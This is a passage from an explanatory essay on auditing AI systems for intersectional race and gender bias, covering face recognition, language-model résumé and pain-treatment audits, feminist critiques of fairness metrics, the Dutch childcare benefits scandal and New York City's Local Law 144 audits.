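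The retest also can't show how well the new versions worked on other faces. Raji and Buolamwini had not given the companies the set of portraits, but *Gender Shades* explained how to assemble it, so a company could have tuned its product to similar photographs. IBM built its own version of the set and reported an error rate of 3.5 percent for darker-skinned women, compared with 17.0 percent in the retest. Most of this difference seems to come from IBM counting only the answers its software gave with at least 99 percent confidence, while Raji and Buolamwini counted every answer.

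Labeling a face male or female, the task that was audited, is also different from recognizing whose face it is, the task police cared about. Success at one therefore did not guarantee success at the other. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology later tested 189 face recognition algorithms on whether two photographs showed the same person. The algorithms produced false matches 10 to 100 times as often for Asian and African American faces as for white faces, depending on the algorithm, and the highest rates were often for African American women.

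In June 2020, during protests over racism and policing in the United States, IBM stopped selling face recognition software. Amazon said it would suspend police use of its software for at least a year, and Microsoft said it would not let police use its own until Congress passed a law. In 2022, Microsoft announced that it would also retire the gender labels. Lower error rates had not settled whether companies should sell such software, since an accurate system can still harm the people it identifies. IBM's attempt to make its software work on more kinds of faces had also raised a consent problem, because the company built a dataset from photographs on the website Flickr, whose users had never agreed to appear in it.

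### Language models and job applicants

More recent audits test large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which some employers now use to screen job applicants. Auditors usually use a method from economists' studies of human employers. They submit the same application under different names, or with a different stated race and sex, and check whether the model's rating changes.

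In 2025, An, Huang and colleagues, in *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models*, had five models score about 361,000 invented résumés from 0 to 100. They assigned experience, education and skills at random and chose names that suggested a Black or white man or woman. All five models scored women higher than similar men, and most scored Black men lower than similar white men. The researchers' own summary, VoxDev's *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025), gives the differences for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, in points relative to white men:

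| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| White | 0 | +0.22 |
| Black | −0.30 | +0.38 |

If there are equal numbers of men and women, Black candidates score only about 0.07 points below white candidates on average, so a test of race alone would hide most of the penalty for Black men. Black women have the highest scores of all, so an auditor who tested only the combined group with the most disadvantages in society at large would also have missed that penalty.

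The differences are small. If an employer interviewed everyone who scored at least 80, about 35 percent of applicants would get an interview. Compared with white men, Black men's chances would be 1.4 percentage points lower and Black women's 1.7 points higher. The impact ratio between Black men and Black women would be about 0.92, which passes the four-fifths rule, but a large employer could still turn away many people because of a gap that size.

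Wilson and Caliskan (2025), in *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening*, also found that Black men fared worst, but their results for women were the opposite. According to HR Dive, a trade publication, the tools in their study favored white-associated names 85 percent of the time and female-associated names only 11 percent of the time. They never favored a Black man's name over a white man's. The studies tested different kinds of software, which may explain part of the difference. Wilson and Caliskan studied retrieval, in which a model ranks résumés by how closely their text matches a job description. An and colleagues asked chatbots to score résumés, and developers train chatbots to avoid answers that look prejudiced.

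### Why the direction changes

Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, used 801 real applications for teaching jobs in Texas, including transcripts of video interviews. They made eight versions of each application, one for each combination of four races and two genders, and had eight models rate them from 1 to 5. The models rated women moderately higher than men and generally rated Black, Hispanic and Asian candidates moderately higher than white ones.

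In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) asked 14 models whether to call a candidate for a phone interview. They gave each model 24,024 pairs of applications that differed only in whether the name suggested a Black or a white person. For the oldest model, GPT-3.5 Turbo from 2023, the rate of yes answers was 2.1 percentage points higher for white candidates. Of the 13 later models, none had a clearly higher rate for white candidates, and seven had a rate 0.6 to 3.0 points higher for Black candidates, even after a correction for testing so many models.

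Gao and colleagues suspect that developers' efforts to remove bias reversed its direction. Gaebler, Goel and colleagues suggest much the same explanation for their own results in *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities* (2025), a later version of their study. The explanation is plausible, but Gao and colleagues' trend relies on a single model for 2023, and other audits of that model got different results.

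| Audit | Task | GPT-3.5 by gender | GPT-3.5 by race |
|---|---|---|---|
| An and colleagues | Score an invented résumé from 0 to 100 | Higher scores for women | Lower scores for Black men than white men, higher for Black women than white women |
| Gaebler and colleagues | Rate a real teaching application from 1 to 5 | Higher ratings for women | Higher ratings for Black, Hispanic and Asian candidates |
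| Gao and colleagues | Answer yes or no to a phone interview | More calls for men | More calls for white candidates |

OpenAI released several versions of GPT-3.5, which may account for some of this. The tasks also differ. In the yes-or-no audit, GPT-3.5 said yes to 91 percent of candidates, so the gap reflects only which few candidates it rejected. An employer can't assume that an audit of a model in one task will predict its bias in another.

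Gao and colleagues created Black and white, male and female versions of their candidates, but they report the gaps for race and gender separately. These single-category tests could miss a pattern like the one An and colleagues found.

Small models that run on an ordinary computer can still score job candidates very differently by gender or race. In *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026) gave six of these models a candidate's explicitly stated gender or race and varied the wording of the job advertisement. Words such as "competitive" and "decisive" lowered women's scores, with an effect of 0.31 on a scale from 0 (no difference) to 1 (complete separation). Phrases such as "seamless cultural fit" lowered non-white candidates' scores, with effects of 0.65 to 0.76. The study tested gender and race separately, so it can't show whether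 the two kinds of wording together would hurt Black women more.

### Tests that find nothing

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, on hiring, lending and emergency medicine. They sent 40,726 requests using names representing every combination of four races and two genders. None of their 36 planned comparisons between groups showed a gap after correction for the number of comparisons. In hiring, the shortlisting rates for Black and white candidates differed by 0.2 percentage points, well within the margin of error.

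Vohra and Ravikiran also examined how the form of an audit affects its result. When they gave models four copies of one application under names suggesting different races, the models ranked all four equally every time. The models also ranked the copies equally when only a hobby or a neighborhood differed, so the ties are not evidence that the models treat races fairly or that they hide bias during tests. The researchers got more informative answers by mixing stronger and weaker applications and spreading them evenly across races. In that test, being listed first helped a candidate about as much as, or more than, any demographic difference they measured.

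A mistake in one of their own checks shows how easily an audit can go wrong. In a test with reworded instructions, the Black names were on different applications from the white names. The rewording seemed to turn Black applicants' small advantage into a disadvantage of about 0.3 points on a five-point scale. When they compared the same applications, the effect almost disappeared.

A model can also appear fair because it can't do its task. Webster (2025), in *Fairness Is Not Enough*, audited eight AI platforms with matched résumés and found biases that changed with the role and with the combination of race and gender. Several platforms that looked relatively unbiased could not tell relevant from irrelevant experience. A program that gives every applicant nearly the same score will pass any test of equal results, including one that compares combined groups.

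The most direct recent test of combined groups comes from medicine. Doctors in the United States have long treated pain less in Black and Hispanic patients than in white patients, and researchers had found that early language models recommended different pain treatment for different race and gender groups. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, gave 17 models, in 24 configurations, the same cases with the patient's race and sex changed. They tested all eight combinations of four races and two sexes, either stating the race and sex or suggesting them through the patient's name, and compared the results for each combination with those for a white man.

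They also measured how often a model changed its answer when nothing about the patient had changed, since a difference between groups means little unless it is larger than this variation. None of the 1,386 comparisons across the models remained statistically significant after correction for the number of tests, and the few differences that stood out within a single model favored Black patients. Pain ratings differed by less than one point out of ten. The evidence on opioids is less reassuring, because in the first part of the study, with four models and six cases, Young and Matthews could not rule out gaps of about 20 percentage points in how often patients received a strong opioid.

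The choice of model affected opioid recommendations far more than the patient's identity did. For the same white man, the share of responses recommending the high dose ranged from 6 to 93 percent across models. A hospital could therefore pass an audit of combined groups and still give all its patients poor advice about pain.

### A public employment agency

These audits used invented or altered cases, so they can isolate the effect of a name but can't show what happens to real applicants. In *Applied and Filtered*, Galdón-Clavell (2026) examined records from Barcelona Activa, the city's economic development agency, which helps employers find staff. Analysts there search a commercial platform called TalentClue for candidates, review the profiles it returns and send the employer a shortlist. The records cover about 497,000 pairings of a candidate with a vacancy, from September 2017 to September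 2022.

Women made up 51.5 percent of registered candidates and 49.8 percent of those hired, so an overall comparison of men and women would have found no significant gap. But for full-time jobs, analysts shortlisted 9.0 percent of women and 11.9 percent of men, a ratio of 0.76. For part-time jobs, women did slightly better than men. Dividing the results by type of job revealed the gap, although this wasn't a test of combined groups.

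The audit did test sex together with age. Among candidates aged 46 to 55, analysts shortlisted 10.4 percent of women and 13.3 percent of men, a reported ratio of 0.77. In the three younger age groups, the ratio was between 0.87 and 0.94. Galdón-Clavell calls this a compounded disadvantage for older women. The gap between the sexes was widest in the 46 to 55 group, but that group also had the highest overall shortlisting rate, so these women were not necessarily the worst-off combined group. The audit found no candidates aged 55 or over, even though people that age make up 15.6 percent of the city's labor force. Comparing shortlisting rates would not reveal this absence, which missing records or exclusion could explain.

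Galdón-Clavell also planned to combine sex with education and with country of origin, but reported combinations only where the groups were large enough, and gave no shortlisting rates for these two. The records contain nothing on candidates' race, skills or experience, and almost a quarter do not give the candidate's gender. TalentClue did not disclose how its ranking worked, and nobody recorded the analysts' search terms. It is therefore impossible to tell whether the gaps came from the ranking, the analysts' choices or differences between the candidates.

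The difference between men's and women's shortlisting rates shrank from 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022, with no recorded attempt to reduce it. Shortlisting rates for everyone roughly halved over the same period, which may partly explain the change. Gaps can evidently narrow without an audit, so a before-and-after comparison alone is weak evidence that publicity works. *Gender Shades* is good evidence that publicity can lead vendors to improve on the task an auditor measures, because two of the companies cited the audit and the largest gains went to the group it had singled out. The audits of hiring models described here offer no comparable evidence because none included a retest of the same vendors after publication. They do support the other claim, that tests of combined groups can reveal gaps that single-category tests hide, although the disadvantaged group may not be the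 one the auditor expected.

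## What would a feminist audit examine besides error rates?

The philosopher Kong (2022) argues in *Are “Intersectionally Fair” AI Algorithms Really Fair to Women of Color?* that equalizing outcomes across combined groups does not make an algorithm fair. Suppose a bank tests its loan software on eight groups, one for each combination of two genders, two races, and two citizenship statuses (US citizen or noncitizen), and adjusts it until all have roughly the same approval rate. The software would then be fair on the narrow reading of intersectionality, but Kong thinks computer scientists who define fairness this way misunderstand both intersectionality and fairness.

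### Attributes in place of oppression

Kong's first objection is that fairness researchers study attributes such as race and gender, while Black feminists were writing about racism and sexism. After *Gender Shades* showed that face software failed most often on darker-skinned women, a developer who thought in terms of attributes could add photographs of them and retrain the software. Kong asks why the photographs were missing. Low-paid online workers often collect the images, and they may pick white or male faces as typical without noticing. Engineering teams with few Black women may not notice either. A worker who does notice can't easily object, because the platform can ban people who don't follow instructions. The omission can therefore happen without anyone intending harm. Adding photographs would improve one product, but the same company might well leave the same people out of the next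 one.

Kong offers this as a likely explanation and does not trace how any of the audited companies collected its images. Her example from Crenshaw's later work on domestic violence is stronger. Services that took white middle-class women as their model often failed women of color, who might be unable to leave a violent partner because of poverty, childcare, biased employers or a lack of help in their own language. Kong goes too far when she concludes that merely splitting women into finer groups does not help. A shelter that counted its clients by race and language would learn which women it was failing, although it would have to talk to them to learn that it needed an interpreter.

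### Choosing the groups

The second objection concerns which groups to test. Kong's *Unfairness in AI* (2022), a short version of the argument on the Blog of the APA, starts with Black women and divides them further into those who are working-class, queer, disabled and so on. An auditor who keeps dividing eventually reaches groups of one. Equal rates would then mean that every applicant has the same chance, and the test would no longer have anything to do with racism or sexism. An auditor who stops earlier has to leave some groups out, which would repeat the mistake of fairness gerrymandering, and Kong argues that critics can call any stopping point arbitrary.

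Kong imagines hiring software trained on 25 years of a company's records. The company hardly ever promoted Asian women, so the software gives them low scores. Suppose Asian men with US citizenship and degrees from West Coast universities also did badly there. Counting outcomes can't show whether these men also need protection or their record is a coincidence.

She objects to two common ways of choosing which groups to test. Some researchers test only groups large enough for reliable figures, which neglects people whom oppression has kept out of the data. Others would test only the attributes that the law protects, but the law was slow to protect people from discrimination over sexual orientation and gender identity. A system may also fail to record the relevant group. If an airport scanner's only options are male and female, nobody can calculate its false alarm rate for nonbinary passengers.

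Kong is right that the data don't determine which groups to compare, but a choice isn't arbitrary if the auditor can give good reasons for it. Evidence that managers passed over Asian women would be a reason to include them as a group, and there may be no comparable evidence about West Coast graduates. Another auditor might weigh the reasons differently, but Kong's alternative has the same problem, because someone who starts with systems of oppression must still decide which ones to investigate. Auditors don't have to leave out small groups either, since the optimist's and pessimist's rules that Himmelreich and colleagues proposed give a range for a group's result even when the data are thin. The part of Kong's objection that still holds is that auditors need to look at history and complaints before they decide whom to compare.

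### Harms that equal rates miss

Kong's third objection is that equal rates are not the same as fairness. Her first example is a graduate program in philosophy, a field where Black people earned only 1.1 percent of US doctorates, according to a 2018 survey. If 30 white men and 3 Black women apply, and the admissions software accepts a third of each group, the program gets 10 white men and 1 Black woman. Kong thinks it might be fairer to accept 2 or all 3 of the women, because they have overcome obstacles the men did not face.

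This example is still about how much each group gets. An auditor could measure the program against Kong's preferred shares as easily as against equal ones, so the example is an argument against equal shares as a target, not against measurement. Rejected applicants could also object to Kong's shares, and an American university that adopted them would probably break the law, because the US Supreme Court ruled against race-conscious admissions in 2023.

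Her other examples are harder to measure with rates. When the scholar Safiya Noble searched Google for "black girls", most of the results were pornographic, although the query contained no sexual words. Google later changed the results. No one was being selected for a loan or a job, so there were no selection rates to compare. An auditor could count demeaning results, but would first have to recognize them as a harm.

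Kong also gives the example of mortgages, where US lenders in 2017 rejected 18.4 percent of Black applicants and 8.8 percent of white ones. Equalizing those rates would leave in place the credit scoring and inherited differences in wealth that helped produce them. She calls removing bias from an existing system "weak" fairness and using algorithms to make society fairer "strong" fairness. For software that predicts who will commit another crime, weak fairness means equalizing its error rates across groups. Strong fairness means asking whether its predictions should be used to keep people in prison longer or to identify who needs help with poverty or addiction.

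### What fairness papers discuss

Kong's account of the field relies on a handful of well-known papers. Ovalle, Subramonian and colleagues (2023) checked it more systematically in *Factoring the Matrix of Domination*. They searched Google Scholar for "intersectionality machine learning", took 75 relevant results and kept the 30 that had appeared in AI venues. They then read each paper for six themes that Patricia Hill Collins and Sirma Bilge consider central to intersectionality. Each theme had three or four questions, such as whether the paper mentioned power. A paper counted as covering a theme if it answered even one of that theme's questions, explicitly or implicitly.

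| Theme | What the reviewers looked for | Share of the 30 papers |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity | Attention to many groups, and to what communities need | 97% |
| Social inequality | The social and historical roots of unequal results | 83% |
| Social justice | A commitment to justice and to the views of disadvantaged people | 83% |
| Relationality | Links between researchers' choices, the systems they build and the people affected | 60% |
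| Social context | The place and background that shaped the research | 57% |
| Power | The researchers' own part in relations of power | 53% |

The themes that fit the narrow reading therefore appeared most often. When Ovalle and colleagues required answers to at least three questions, the share of papers counted as discussing relationality fell from 60 to 7 percent. None of the papers they classed as engineering discussed inequality, relationality, context or power. Of the papers that cited earlier work on intersectionality, 64 percent discussed power, compared with 25 percent of those that didn't. But even the papers that discussed power often described it as belonging to the software, and included little about the people who had chosen the software's purpose.

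The sample is small and comes from a single search, and three people independently assessed only 11 of the 30 papers. Kong's article is among the 30, and the sample would probably have scored lower on power without such critics. The review is good evidence that researchers tend to use the word "intersectionality" in its narrow sense. It doesn't test whether a team that writes about power builds a fairer system.

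### From criticism to procedure

Vethman, Smit and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness Beyond the Algorithmic Frame*, tried to turn this criticism into advice that AI professionals could follow. They collected the papers that mentioned intersectionality at two conferences on the ethics of AI, 268 in all, and kept the 63 that used the idea in its broad sense. From these they extracted 206 recommendations, which they sorted into 17 groups and then into five themes:

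- Collaboration: bring in social scientists and people who know the field before the technical work begins, and make it safe for them to disagree.
- Position: write down who is on the team and whose perspective is missing, and keep a record of decisions and objections.
- Community: give affected people some control over how they take part, pay them, and provide a safe way to complain.
- Power and context: work out who started the project, who benefits, who could be harmed and who has a say.
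- Data and metrics: ask whether AI suits the problem at all, combine figures with interviews, and document the limits of both.

Twenty-seven people from a Dutch research institute, including data scientists, project managers and a human rights lawyer, tried out a draft. They discussed its themes in groups, then answered a survey about how important and understandable they found intersectionality, whether they felt attacked, and whether the advice was practical enough. They thought the approach would help them argue for outside expertise and community involvement. But they doubted that they could question a project's goal, since funders sometimes require an AI solution. Some were so afraid of having blind spots that they hesitated to try the approach, and they wanted a checklist.

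The participants all volunteered because the subject interested them, so other professionals may be less receptive. More importantly, the session tested whether professionals found the advice usable, but nobody applied it to a system and checked whether the system changed. Vethman and colleagues also acknowledge that they have not checked their advice against the priorities of activists or people harmed by algorithms.

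In *Toward Substantive Intersectional Algorithmic Fairness*, Mirsch, Wegner and colleagues (2025) offer ten "desiderata" that they regard as minimum requirements. They wrote them for people who design, deploy or assess systems, and an auditor could turn each one into something to look for.

| Requirement | What an auditor could look for |
|---|---|
| 1. Question the neutrality of decisions | Whether a hiring tool recognizes skills that people gain outside paid work, such as by caring for others |
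| 2. Make positionality explicit | Who built the system, and what they took for granted |
| 3. Name the oppression | Whether a report writes "bias" where it means racism or sexism |
| 4. Question social categories | Who defined the categories, and whom they leave out |
| 5. Don't rank forms of oppression | Whether testers chose groups for their relevance or because the data were easy to get |
| 6. Map power | Who owns the data, who sets the rules and who controls access to jobs or benefits |
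| 7. Expect small changes to affect groups differently | What a new cut-off does to each group over several years |
| 8. Match the purpose to the context and the effects | Whether the system addresses the cause of the problem, and whether something simpler would work |
| 9. Examine privilege as well as disadvantage | Whether the system overrates people from advantaged groups |
| 10. Look for constructive uses | Whether the system could uncover discrimination or direct resources to people who lack them |

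Several of these requirements call for more measurement. Mirsch and colleagues describe a labor market program that met the fairness criteria in how it distributed places. Unemployment did not improve, however, because the model underestimated women's risk of long-term unemployment. An auditor who checked only who got a place would have missed the problem. The ninth requirement is also partly statistical, since an auditor must compare a system's predictions for white men with their actual outcomes to tell whether it overrates them.

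Mirsch and colleagues say their requirements are often complex and costly to carry out, and call for studies of whether organizations can meet them. Neither these requirements nor the advice from Vethman and colleagues has yet been tested on a real system.

### Positionality statements

Both groups recommend a positionality statement, a written account of a team's social position and how it may shape the team's choices. Mirsch and colleagues include one about themselves. They are three women and one man, all white, who work at universities in Germany and the Netherlands. All have training in gender studies, and all but one in computational methods. Readers can tell from these details which experiences the team may lack.

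Such a statement changes nothing by itself. One participant in the Dutch session, who described himself as a white man researching bias, asked "what does that mean for how I do bias research?" Vethman and colleagues suggest returning to the statement at each important decision and recording how the team's position may have affected that decision. For instance, a team auditing welfare software might note that none of its members has ever claimed benefits, and then hire someone who has. Readers can check whether the team did that, but not whether its self-examination was sincere.

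Vethman and colleagues also warn that the women or queer people on a team may come from the most privileged part of their group. Crenshaw's image of the basement illustrated this problem. Stating who paid for an audit would be just as important.

### Whether to build the system at all

An ordinary bias audit ends with a pass or with something to fix, but a feminist audit can also conclude that a system shouldn't be used. Vethman and colleagues want teams to begin with what they call the zero question, whether AI is suitable for the problem at all. Mirsch and colleagues argue for "principled non-deployment" when the foreseeable harm comes mainly from entrenched social conditions that the system can't remedy, or when preventing the harm would take knowledge or resources that no change to the software could supply. They also argue that if collecting more information about a vulnerable group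 would endanger its members more than it would help them, developers should redesign the system so that it doesn't need the information. This limits the usual advice to fix small samples by gathering more data.

The principle leaves open how much harm is too much and who decides. If a company abandons hiring software and goes back to managers who discriminate more, the people the decision was meant to protect will be worse off. An auditor who recommends against a system should therefore also examine what would replace it, which again requires measurement.

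### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Together, these proposals would have an auditor ask who commissioned a system, whom it targeted, who could contest its decisions, and whether it should have existed, as well as how often it is wrong.

The Dutch childcare benefits scandal is a useful case to try them on. For years, the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused parents of fraud and demanded that they repay their childcare benefits. It used software that scored claims for risk to help decide which to investigate. According to Vethman and colleagues, the authority unfairly targeted 26,000 families, and the scandal came to light in 2019. The government resigned over it in January 2021.

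The tax authority that commissioned the system also paid the benefits and pursued the debts. Politicians had demanded tougher action after a 2013 fraud case involving Bulgarian migrants. The people who wanted the system therefore stood to gain from catching fraud, while false accusations harmed parents.

*AI & Intersectionality*, a policy toolkit from DIVERSIFAIR, the EU-funded project that also produced the study by Vethman and colleagues, lists income, family structure and national origin among the data the system used. The system disproportionately flagged families with immigrant backgrounds, which a test by nationality alone could have revealed. The combination of data suggests that single mothers with low incomes and foreign roots may have fared worst, and Vethman and colleagues mention Black single mothers of Surinamese descent, whom the Dutch welfare system had long disregarded. But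 neither account gives the rate at which the software flagged any combined group, so the size of any extra disadvantage is unknown, and a feminist audit would need the same figures as an ordinary one to measure it.

Parents had little chance of contesting a decision. The officials who reviewed high-risk claims did not know why the software had given a claim a high score, so they couldn't explain it to the family. The authority often demanded a whole year's benefit back over a small mistake or a missing document, and the country's highest administrative court accepted this until 2019. Equal error rates would not have solved this problem. Even if the software had flagged every group at the same rate, the authority would still have pushed families of all backgrounds into debt.

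The hardest of the four questions is whether the system should have existed, because an agency that pays benefits has to check some claims and needs a way to choose them. But as long as a small mistake could cost a family a year's benefit and the courts offered no protection, no adjustment to the model could have made it safe. The principle of non-deployment would have ruled it out. If penalties had been proportionate and the appeals process had worked, the authority could have considered software again, but not software that used national origin. It would also have had to show that the software was better than random checks, which can't single out immigrants.

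These answers benefit from hindsight. They show that an auditor could have found serious faults without calculating any error rates, because the repayment rules were not secret, but the tax authority might not have listened.

### Replies to the critics

Defenders of the narrow reading can point out that measurement has exposed real harms and that regulators can enforce a numerical standard. Schelenz (2025), herself one of the critics, supports this in *Black feminism and Artificial Intelligence*. Some queer theorists distrust categories such as "woman" because using them can reinforce the gender roles that feminists oppose. Schelenz replies that Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru used such categories to draw attention to discrimination, and that their work, including Buolamwini's testimony to Congress, shaped efforts to regulate face recognition. She also cites the argument that American law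 gives rights to people who can establish themselves as its subjects, so Black women who gave up the category would find it harder to claim legal protection.

This reply refutes only those who want to abandon measurement, which the main critics don't want to do. Kong calls equal rates across combined groups "a step forward", and Ovalle and colleagues write that they "do not reject subgroup fairness outright". Schelenz thinks such campaigns relieve the worst discrimination without changing the thinking that causes it, and recommends pursuing structural change and small practical steps together.

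A second reply is that broad criteria are hard to verify and almost impossible to fail. A hiring tool with an impact ratio of 0.70 fails the four-fifths rule whatever its maker says, but a company that has to "question neutrality" can write two thoughtful pages and change nothing else. Mirsch and colleagues avoid fixed tests because they think a checklist would reduce intersectionality to the kind of formality they are criticizing. Their approach is reasonable for researchers, but regulators can't use it.

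The reply therefore holds against several of the ten requirements as they stand, but not against the broad reading as a whole. An auditor can turn some of the broad reading's questions into tests that a system could fail, such as whether the Dutch tax authority gave parents the reasons for a decision. An auditor can also count how many people appeal, how long they wait and how often they win, and can ask for a dated document showing that someone considered not using the software.

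Fairness researchers may also say that ending oppression is not their job. Kong anticipates this objection and agrees that computer scientists are not solely responsible, but she argues that their work affects prison sentences, jobs and loans, and that they can share the burden with other disciplines and with communities. Her argument shows that somebody has to do the wider work, but not that every statistician must. A researcher who finds a better way to test small groups has done something useful, even without studying the history of housing.

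The division of labor is reasonable if researchers who have only compared rates don't call a system "intersectionally fair", and if they take responsibility for the choices within their own part of the work. Ovalle and colleagues, for example, criticize Foulds and colleagues for testing a fairness method on predictions of reoffending, a task that Ovalle and colleagues think only helps to sustain mass imprisonment. An organization that uses a system has less justification for dividing the work this way. It can leave questions of power and history out of its statistical audit only if it has asked someone else to answer them.

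The last reply is that auditors often lack the access or authority to ask broader questions. One participant in the Dutch session said that in most projects, people try to get as much as possible out of the available data without asking whether the analysis will address the problem. An outside auditor may see only a system's outputs, as in the Barcelona audit. A hired auditor sees more, but depends on a client who is unlikely to pay for a report concluding that its product should not exist. This reply describes audits correctly, but it is a reason to change the auditor's position rather than drop the questions. An auditor can ask who commissioned a system and how often people win their appeals, but a contract or a law has to oblige the owner to answer.

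## What happened when laws began to ask for such audits?

In July 2023, New York City became the first jurisdiction to make employers commission bias audits of the commercial software they use in hiring. Its Local Law 144 requires employers to publish results for combined groups, such as Black women, as well as for women and Black applicants overall. The European Union's AI Act requires the makers of hiring software to look for bias but doesn't specify which groups they must compare. The US federal government has meanwhile turned against much of this work, and in a 2025 order on AI the president listed intersectionality among the ideas he objected to.

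### What New York's rules require

The law covers employers and employment agencies that use software to screen job applicants or candidates for promotion. Under the New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), it applies only if they rely on the software's score or ranking alone, give it more weight than any other criterion, or use it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's.

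Such an employer must have had the tool audited within the past year by an independent auditor, who can't have helped build, sell or use it and can't have a financial interest in the employer or the vendor. The employer, not the vendor, is responsible for meeting this requirement. *Auditing Work* (Groves and colleagues, 2024) attributes this mainly to the limits of the city's jurisdiction, since most vendors are probably based elsewhere.

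The auditor calculates 23 impact ratios, one for each of two sexes, seven racial or ethnic categories and the fourteen combinations of sex and race or ethnicity. If the tool gives scores, the auditor uses the share of each group that scored above the median. The employer posts the ratios on its website, along with the number of applicants in each category, the source of the data and the number of people whose sex or race is unknown. It must also give applicants ten business days' notice that it will use the tool. The notice must explain how to request another selection process, but the employer doesn't have to offer one.

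The law sets no minimum ratio. Under this law, an employer can keep using software that selects Asian women at a third of the rate of the most-selected group, as long as the employer publishes the figure. The city's lawmakers relied on publicity, expecting that applicants would avoid employers with bad results and that employers would press vendors for fairer tools.

The required audit does not cover disability, age, religion or pregnancy. A tool could reject nearly every disabled woman, or every Black man over 50, and the published tables would not show it.

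### The 2 percent rule

An auditor may leave a category out of the impact ratios if it makes up less than 2 percent of the data. The department added this option to its final rules after public comments on an earlier draft. Its own worked example, an invented tool that screened 2,571 applicants, shows which groups an auditor could leave out.

| Test | Lowest impact ratio | Group with the lowest ratio |
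|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.979 | Women |
| Race or ethnicity | 0.84 | Black applicants |
| Sex and race combined | 0.789 | Native American or Alaska Native women |

The only ratio below four-fifths is for Native American or Alaska Native women, of whom the tool selected 7 out of 17. They make up 0.7 percent of the applicants, so an auditor could omit their ratio and report none below four-fifths. The auditor would still have to give the reason for the omission and report the group's size and selection rate, from which a determined reader could work out the missing ratio.

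The rule has some statistical justification, since selecting just one more of these 17 women would have raised their ratio to 0.90. But the rule depends on a group's share of the data, while the reliability of an estimate depends mostly on the number of people in the group. In a dataset of 100,000 applicants, an auditor could leave out a group of 1,900, even though the margin of error for its selection rate would be only about 2 percentage points. In the department's second example, which has 168 applicants, a group of 4 people is large enough to stay in the audit.

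*What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, 2025) compares the threshold with the city's 2020 census figures. Native American and Alaska Native women are 0.11 percent of the population and Pacific Islander women are 0.02 percent, and the shares for men are nearly the same. Women of two or more races are 1.83 percent and men of two or more races are 1.57 percent. If a tool's applicants mirrored the city's population, an auditor could leave out all six groups, which together include about 253,000 residents.

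Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, whose company sells software for these audits, want the city to abolish the rule. They overstate the problem when they write that the law "systematically excludes" such groups, because auditors can choose to include them and some applicant pools contain more of them. Abolishing the rule would also bring back ratios that depend on one or two people. Requiring auditors to report the ratio with its margin of error, however small the group, would address both problems.

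### How many employers published an audit

For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) asked 155 Cornell University students to search for the audits in the autumn of 2023 as if they were looking for work. They covered 391 employers, most of which had recently hired Cornell graduates, and spent up to 30 minutes on each. The study found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Of the 267 employers with open jobs in New York, 14 (about 5 percent) had posted an audit.

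The other 95 percent did not necessarily break the law. Some may not use such software, and others may have decided that theirs doesn't carry enough weight to count. Two employers can use the same program and reach opposite conclusions, because the definition depends on how much each one relies on the score, which outsiders can't check. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance", meaning that the absence of an audit doesn't show whether an employer obeyed the law. When they wrote to the employers, 26 replied, and 23 said the law did not apply to them. One said it used such tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in New York.

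The definition was narrower than civil society groups had wanted. During the drafting, they warned that employers would use the condition about weight to declare themselves exempt, but the city kept it, as industry commenters had asked. Groves and colleagues analysed 46 of the comments and interviewed 16 experts and practitioners in the second half of 2023. They concluded that industry lobbying had narrowed the law so far that most companies considered their tools exempt.

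Their interviewees also said that when an employer did order an audit, the vendor often held the data and was reluctant to release it. Guidance on choosing the data was so loose that, as one auditor put it, someone acting in bad faith "could very easily pick rows that would give stellar results". The rules prohibit guessing an applicant's race or sex, but auditors reported that people in the business still inferred both from names. One client had no data on gender and assumed an even split, because about half the US population is female. An audit based on that assumption can't reveal anything about women, let alone Black women.

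Some auditors saw benefits. Clients who at first denied that their software could be biased came to accept the results, and one auditor said the law had prompted companies to write down what their AI systems did. These are changes in how companies talk and keep records, and the interviews don't establish that any tool became fairer.

One problem is that the law gives auditors no right to test the software themselves. Cen and Alur (2024) argue in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that every auditor should at least be able to submit inputs of their choice and see the outputs. An auditor with that access could submit matched résumés for Native American women even if only 17 had ever applied. The auditor would still need the employer's records to learn what happened to the real applicants.

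### What the published ratios show

The reports that Wright and colleagues collected contained 386 impact ratios, and only nine were below 0.8. Another 20 percent of the ratios, mostly those for Indigenous groups, were missing because of the 2 percent rule.

Selective publication may explain the good results. Auditors said in interviews that many tools on the market, perhaps most, would violate the four-fifths rule, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer took down a report with ratios below 0.8 before the students began their search. An employer's lawyers might well advise withholding a bad ratio, because a rejected applicant could use it as evidence in court. The fine for not publishing is at most $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 for one violation that lasts a year.

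For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent more than a year assembling a larger collection of 116 audits in 44 reports published up to early November 2024. In 53 percent of these audits, at least one ratio was below 0.8. This does not necessarily contradict the earlier study, because a full audit has 23 ratios. If 2.3 percent of ratios were below 0.8, as in the Cornell collection, and they were scattered at random, about four audits in ten would contain at least one.

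None of the ratios below 0.8 came from the tables that divided applicants by sex alone, so an auditor who ran only that test would have found nothing to report about any of the 116. This is evidence from commercial hiring tools that a single-category test can miss large gaps. It is less clear how much the combined groups add to a test by race, because Gerchick and colleagues report the low ratios from the race tables and the combined tables together. Some of the low ratios may also be due to chance, since there are fourteen combined groups and they are small.

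Missing data make even the good ratios doubtful. In 83 percent of the audits, the sex or race of some applicants was unknown, and in several the unknown applicants far outnumbered the known ones. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how low each ratio could be if all the unknown applicants belonged to the group in question. On that extreme assumption, 70 percent of the ratios could be below 0.8. When they instead assumed that the unknown applicants had the same mix of sex and race as the known ones, the figure was 28 percent.

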